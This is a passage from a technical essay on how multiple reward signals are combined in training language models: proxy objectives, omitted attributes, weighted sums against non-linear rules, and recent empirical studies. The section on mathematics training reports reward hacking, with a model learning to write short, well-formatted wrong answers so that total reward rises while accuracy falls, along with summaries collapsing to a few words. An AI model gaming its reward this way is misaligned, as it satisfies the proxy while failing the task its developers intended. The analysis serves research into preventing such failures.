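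The loss also depends on how hard we optimise. Suppose the starting model uses the whole budget of 10 and is equally likely to split it in any way. Its average true utility is 3.93. Under the KL-penalised objective described earlier, a penalty constant γ of 1 leaves this average almost unchanged, because the sum is flat. The average falls to 2.58 with γ = 0.02 and to 0.88 with γ = 0.002. A flat reward gives less protection under GRPO, which divides the differences between rewards in a group by the standard deviation of those rewards, so a gap of 0.02 can have as much effect as a gap of 2.

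### Leaving an attribute out

If the developer can't measure clarity and rewards correctness alone, the policy again ends up at (10,0). If true utility is the square root of xy, the loss is total. If it is x + y, there is no loss, because every way of dividing the budget is worth 10. If it is max(x, y), there is also no loss, because putting everything into one attribute is the best choice.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study a general version of this problem. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. A cost function that rises with every attribute limits which states are feasible, and each attribute has a minimum value. The person gives a machine a proxy utility that depends on only some of the attributes. The machine then moves through feasible states until it maximises the proxy.

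Their first theorem is that if this process settles, every attribute the proxy omits ends up at its lowest possible value. Otherwise, the machine could lower an omitted attribute slightly without affecting the proxy, and use the freed resources to raise one that the proxy includes.

The theorem doesn't cover a reward that includes every attribute but combines them wrongly, which Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* treats as a separate kind of proxy. But with a fixed budget and constant costs, optimising a weighted sum has much the same effect as leaving attributes out. The optimiser spends the whole budget on the attribute that earns the most reward per unit of cost and leaves the others at their minimum levels.

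Leaving an attribute out of the proxy can be harmful even if the attributes don't interact. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends content. True utility is the sum of four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The squares of the four scores can add up to at most 100, so each further point on an attribute uses more of that limit than the last. Utility is highest, at 20, when each attribute scores 5. If the proxy includes only revenue and engagement, and no score can go below 0, optimising it raises those two to 7.1 each and lowers the others to 0. Total utility falls to 14.1, a loss of 29%.

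Complements can make this loss much larger. If true utility were four times the geometric mean of the scores, the best state would again be worth 20, but the state that maximises the proxy would be worth 0.

### When is the loss unlimited?

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give a condition under which optimising an incomplete proxy can make things arbitrarily bad. For every utility level u, the set of states that satisfy the cost limit and are worth at least u, ignoring the floors, must be compact. Here, that means the set includes its boundary and doesn't extend forever in any direction. Roughly, if we keep changing the world in one direction, we must eventually either exceed the cost limit or fall below u.

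They prove that compactness holds exactly when, for every incomplete proxy and every u, however low, optimising the proxy eventually brings true utility down to u or below, as long as the floor of an unmentioned attribute is low enough. The plain sum x + y with the budget x + y ≤ 10 fails the compactness condition, because we can trade y for x forever without changing utility.

One set of assumptions that guarantees compactness involves no interactions at all. Utility and cost are both sums of one term per attribute, and the utility gained per unit of cost falls towards zero as an attribute increases. (The cost of a further unit must also stay above some positive minimum.)

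Neth makes two objections to compactness as an account of when proxies fail. The first is that the result depends on the attributes having low floors. In his example, which satisfies compactness, true utility is x + y, the budget is 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, and neither attribute can go below 0. Maximising x leads to about (4.25, 0), with a utility of 4.25. This is a loss if the starting point was (3, 3), where utility is 6, but a gain if it was (2, 2), where utility is 4. The floor limits the harm because the machine can't reduce y any further.

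The second objection is that compactness excludes any utility with a lower limit. If we put x + y through a sigmoid function, which squeezes it between 0 and 1, compactness no longer holds, even though the ranking of states stays the same and maximising x leads to the same bad state. This matters for reward models because many scoring scales have a lowest mark. If an answer's true value can't fall below 0, compactness fails however badly a proxy works.

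Neth proposes two other conditions:

- *Minimal Balance:* in every feasible state with the highest true utility, some unmentioned attribute is above its floor.
- *Actual Balance:* in the starting state, some unmentioned attribute is above its floor, and every feasible state where that attribute is at its floor is worse than the starting state.

By the theorem about floors, fully optimising the proxy misses the best outcome if Minimal Balance holds. If Actual Balance holds, full optimisation ends in a worse state than it started from. In the example with 2^x + 2^y, Minimal Balance holds wherever we start, while Actual Balance holds at (3,3) but not at (2,2). Both conditions describe only where optimisation ends up, so we can't tell from them how soon utility starts to fall, or whether it rises first.

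### Which condition covers complements?

None of them does so exactly. Neth proves that his two conditions still hold after any change of scale that preserves the ranking of states. Such a change can alter the sign of an interaction, as we saw earlier, so neither condition can be equivalent to complementarity. The table shows what happens when we maximise x alone and y can fall to 0.

| True utility | Attributes are | Budget | Best possible | After maximising x |
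|---|---|---|---|---|
| √(xy) | complements | x + y ≤ 10 | 5 | 0 |
| log x + log y | additive | x + y ≤ 10 | 3.22 | falls without limit |
| x + y | additive | x + y ≤ 10 | 10 | 10 |
| x + y | additive | 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20 | 6.64 | 4.25 |
| √(x + y) | substitutes | 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20 | 2.58 | 2.06 |
| max(x, y) | substitutes | x + y ≤ 10 | 10 | 10 |

Minimal Balance holds in the four rows with a loss and fails in the other two. Losses occur with complements, substitutes and additive utilities. The utilities in the first two rows rank all answers with positive scores identically, so the same proxy does the same kind of damage in both, although only the first has an interaction.

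Misstating the interaction between complements doesn't always cause a loss either. Suppose correctness c and clarity l run from 0 to 1 and can add up to at most 1. With the earlier utility 2c + l + 3cl, the best answer has c = 2/3 and l = 1/3 and a utility of 2.33, while maximising correctness alone gives 2, a loss of 14%. If the interaction is 0.5 instead of 3, the attributes are still complements, but the best answer has c = 1 and l = 0, so a reward that leaves out clarity loses nothing.

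Whether it is dangerous to omit an attribute depends on whether the mentioned attributes can compensate for it within the budget. If an answer's value is the square root of xy, nothing can compensate for a clarity of 0, so Actual Balance holds for any starting answer with positive scores on both attributes. But if clarity can't fall below 1, maximising correctness leads to (9,1), which is worth 3. This is an improvement for a model that started at (2,2), which is worth 2. A developer can therefore judge whether an omission is dangerous by working out how good an answer can be when the missing attribute is as low as the policy could make it.

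### Limiting the damage

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse two remedies, one of which is to hold the unmentioned attributes constant. If the proxy equals true utility with those attributes fixed at their starting levels, any gain in the proxy is a real gain. Starting at (3,3) with a budget of 10, the machine could then move to (7,3), which raises the square root of xy from 3 to 4.58. This is short of the best possible 5 but much better than 0. However, the machine must leave alone attributes that the developer may be unable to list or measure.

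The other remedy is to keep changing the proxy. They define an attribute's sensitivity as the extra utility from a little more of it, divided by the extra cost. At (8,2), the sensitivity of correctness is 0.25 and that of clarity is 1, so the proxy should mention clarity. It should stop favouring clarity at (5,5), where the sensitivities are equal. They prove that mentioning the most sensitive attributes guarantees an improvement as long as the machine doesn't waste resources and moves slowly compared with how often the person updates the proxy. If we mention only the most and least sensitive attributes at each step and hold the rest constant, the process reaches the best state. (These results assume that utility is concave and the set of feasible states is convex.)

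For a reward model, the closest equivalent is to collect new comparisons as the policy changes. A weighted sum that is accurate near the policy's current answers can still reward the right changes to them, even if it gets the interaction wrong elsewhere. With complements, though, the weights need to be checked more often, because the value of added clarity changes with correctness, even if clarity stays the same.

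Neth doubts that changing the proxy solves the problem. To choose the right attributes, we have to measure each one and know how sensitive true utility is to it. If we could do that, we might not need a proxy. He suggests the less ambitious rule of stopping optimisation when true utility starts to fall. This requires only a sense of whether things are getting better or worse, but it may fail if the harm is delayed or has some other cause.

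### Compromises that a weighted sum cannot select

The trade-off frontier is the set of achievable outcomes where no attribute can improve without another getting worse. Its shape determines whether a weighted sum can select a balanced answer.

| Frontier | Equally weighted sum selects | √(xy) selects |
|---|---|---|
| x² + y² = 100 (bulges outwards) | (7.1, 7.1) | (7.1, 7.1) |
| x + y = 10 (straight) | all tie | (5, 5) |
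| √x + √y = √10 (curves inwards) | (10, 0) or (0, 10) | (2.5, 2.5) |

We saw earlier that no weighted sum can choose (4,4) over both (9,1) and (1,9). Nor can one choose (2.5, 2.5) over both extremes of the frontier that curves inwards. The midpoint of those extremes, (5,5), is better on both attributes, and its weighted sum is the average of theirs, so at least one extreme has a higher weighted sum than the balanced answer. The same argument applies wherever the frontier is non-convex, meaning that its points lie below a line between two other achievable points.

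In *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, Lu and Jiang (2026) mention an earlier analysis of when a weighted sum can recover a whole non-convex frontier, but consider its assumptions too strong for language models.

A non-linear rule can select the balanced answer only if it penalises imbalance strongly enough. If the answers score (9, 1), (1, 9) and (2.5, 2.5), the geometric mean ranks either unbalanced answer above the balanced one, by 3 to 2.5, while the minimum ranks the balanced answer highest, by 2.5 to 1.

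### Wrong rewards and failed training

When training on a sum produces a bad policy, either the reward is wrong or the training failed to maximise it. We can often tell which by comparing the bad policy's reward with that of a policy we prefer. If the bad policy gets more reward, the reward is wrong. If it gets less, the reward ranks the two policies correctly, and training failed to find the better one.

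*C-MORAL* (Gao, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) compares aggregation rules most directly. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter language model to modify drug molecules. For each molecule, the model had to improve the properties that fell short of a target and keep the others within a narrow range. The table shows averages over five tasks with three or four properties each. GDPO is a variant of GRPO that rescales each property's scores within a group before combining them across properties. Similarity measures how much of the original molecule's structure remains.

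| Training | Success rate | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 33.7% | 0.58 |
| GRPO, average | 24.2% | 0.35 |
| GRPO, geometric mean | 39.7% | 0.58 |
| GRPO, geometric mean with sigmoid scaling | 48.9% | 0.59 |
| GDPO, average | 9.5% | 0.28 |
| GDPO, smooth minimum | 37.3% | 0.57 |
| GDPO, smooth minimum with sigmoid scaling | 47.0% | 0.59 |

The fair comparison for GRPO is 24.2% with the average against 39.7% with the geometric mean. The further rise to 48.9% comes from converting each property to a common scale from 0 to 1, which Gao and colleagues didn't try with the average. The gain from 24.2% to 39.7% could also partly reflect differences in scale. Multiplying one property by 10 gives it ten times the weight in an average, but doesn't change how the geometric mean ranks molecules. The GDPO results are evidence against this explanation, because GDPO already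 puts the properties on a similar scale, and the average did even worse there.

A molecule counts as a success only if every property passes, so true utility is strongly complementary by definition. The experiment is good evidence that an average is a poor reward for such a goal, but it can't show that people's values have this form. Gao and colleagues attribute the average's failure to a non-convex frontier between drug properties. That is plausible, but they support it with a general claim about such frontiers and an illustration rather than a measured frontier.

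In mathematics, both explanations seem to apply. Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen3-4B with three equally weighted rewards, for a correct answer, the required format and a suitable length. The model learned to write short, well-formatted wrong answers, and within five training steps its total reward rose from 1.45 to 1.97 out of 3 while its share of correct answers fell from 26% to 9%.

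The table gives average scores on three sets of test problems. PPO is an older training algorithm that uses a second network to predict rewards.

| Training | Accuracy | Format | Length | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 55.9 | 25.6 | 56.4 | 46.0 |
| Equal weights, GRPO | 37.5 | 94.4 | 94.2 | 75.4 |
| Equal weights, GDPO | 52.5 | 86.2 | 85.8 | 74.9 |
| Equal weights, PPO | 54.3 | 53.5 | 55.8 | 54.5 |
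| Extra weight on accuracy, GRPO | 45.9 | 97.2 | 97.1 | 80.1 |
| Extra weight on recently improving rewards, GRPO | 51.2 | 95.6 | 95.5 | 80.7 |
| AMRP, GRPO | 60.7 | 70.2 | 69.3 | 66.8 |

Two of the other GRPO models beat the equally weighted one on all three scores, so they would also score higher on the equally weighted sum it was trained to maximise. Yuan and colleagues suggest this happened because format and length are easy to learn and so improve first. Once most answers are short and wrong, they suggest, few groups contain a correct answer for GRPO to reinforce.

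PPO kept accuracy at 54.3 with the same equal weights, but its average score was much lower, so it may have preserved accuracy by optimising the sum less. The GDPO result is stronger evidence of a training failure because GDPO reached nearly the same average as GRPO with accuracy 15 points higher.

AMRP, Yuan and colleagues' method, gives more weight to rewards that are low, unstable or not improving. At each step it still uses a weighted sum, so it adds no interactions. It had the highest accuracy, but its average was 8.6 points below GRPO's with equal weights. To prefer AMRP, we have to think that accuracy deserves more weight, or that format and length are worth little in a wrong answer.

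On the hardest test problems, from the AIME competition, the equally weighted model got only 7% right but scored 93% for both format and length, for a total of 1.94 out of 3. AMRP got 32% right and scored 43% and 42%, for a total of 1.16. The equally weighted model therefore had a much higher total despite getting far fewer answers right. If format and length counted only in correct answers, AMRP would score higher, with at least 0.32 against at most 0.20, so the reward was wrong as well, at least on these problems.

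In question answering with citations, AMRP beat fixed weights on correctness and citation quality for both models tested. This again suggests a training failure. AMRP's advantage was only about half a point out of 100 when the rewards were for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, which tend to rise together.

### The same rule with different models

Lu and Jiang trained several models for accuracy, conciseness and clarity on mathematics problems. Qwen2.5-1.5B reached a final accuracy of 0.535 when they trained it for accuracy alone, but only 0.359 when they used an equally weighted sum of all three rewards. Most of the decline therefore came from adding the other objectives rather than from general instability in training.

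One study compared nine algorithms for combining objectives. On two versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B, eight of the nine lost at least 0.10 from their peak accuracy. These included smooth Tchebycheff scalarisation, a non-linear rule that concentrates on the objective furthest behind. On Qwen3-1.7B, only the weighted sum lost that much. The same rule gave different results with different models, so the aggregation rule alone can't explain the decline.

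Lu and Jiang derive a rule for small training steps that explains how an objective can fall while the total score rises. An objective changes by approximately the step size times its covariance with the total score, across the answers the model currently gives. Suppose accuracy has a variance of 0.10 and covariances of −0.08 with conciseness and −0.05 with clarity. With equal weights of 1, its covariance with the total is 0.10 − 0.08 − 0.05 = −0.03, so accuracy falls. Doubling accuracy's weight changes this to +0.07, so accuracy rises. These covariances describe which attributes occur together in the model's answers, so accuracy can fall this way even if people's values are additive.

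This rule explains only some of the declines. Under the weighted sum, Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy fell from about 0.50 to 0.36, although the covariance between accuracy and the total was negative for almost none of the training prompts. Lu and Jiang say such mismatches arise because the rule covers only one small step at a time.

Their own method, COVER, raises an objective's weight when its covariance falls below a target. With the highest target tested, final accuracy rose from 0.358 to 0.435, but conciseness fell from 0.959 to 0.859. The original policy therefore scores slightly higher on an equally weighted sum of the two. If we prefer COVER's policy, the weights were at least part of the problem.

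The summarisation results look more like the effect of a missing interaction. Under the weighted sum, summaries shrank from 44 tokens to about 4. Faithfulness to the source rose, but coverage of its content fell from 0.241 to 0.054. A summary of a few words can avoid errors by leaving out almost everything, and a sum rewards this even if readers see little value in accuracy without content. COVER, which changes only the weights, didn't prevent the collapse.

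### When non-linear rules do worse

A rule that rewards balance is also a mistake if people don't value balance. Suppose true utility is max(x, y) and the budget is x + y = 10. Maximising the geometric mean gives (5,5), which is worth 5, while (10,0) is worth 10. With ten attributes, an even split loses 90% of the possible value. A non-linear rule can also lose value when true utility is additive. If true utility is 0.9x + 0.1y, maximising the geometric mean still gives (5,5), which is worth 5, while (10,0) is worth 9.

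Strict rules can also prevent a system from doing anything useful. *Soft maximin approaches to Multi-Objective Decision-making for encoding human intuitive values* (Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas, 2021) discusses a system that maximises its lowest score across dozens of objectives and can always choose to do nothing, which scores 0 on all of them. Almost any action will make something slightly worse, so the system will usually do nothing. For example, an action with an independent 5% chance of harming each of 30 objectives has a 79% chance of harming at least one. With five objectives, the chance is only 23%.

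One of Smith and colleagues' softer rules converts a gain of x to ln(x + 1) and a loss of x to 1 − e^x, then adds the results. The rule is therefore additive, like the transformed rewards described earlier. A gain of 5 on one objective and a loss of 1 on another give 1.79 − 1.72 = +0.07, so the system acts. If the loss is 2, the total is −4.60, and the system does nothing.

Non-linear rules can also concentrate training on an objective that the model can't improve. Under an equally weighted geometric mean, the effect of a small gain in one score is inversely proportional to that score, so a score of 0.01 gets 90 times as much emphasis as a score of 0.9. This helps if the low score reflects a neglected skill, but wastes training if the requirement is impossible or the judge marks it wrongly. Under the minimum, as we saw with rubrics, only gains in the lowest score count.

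Finally, a rule that produces more balanced answers can reduce the average size of the gains. When Gao and colleagues tested their Mistral model on new combinations of properties, GRPO with the geometric mean and sigmoid scaling raised the success rate from 24.4% to 39.5%, but the average relative improvement in the properties that needed it fell from 27.3 to 19.5. The trained model is clearly better for a chemist who needs every property to pass, but it may be worse for one who wants a few exceptional molecules and can discard the rest.
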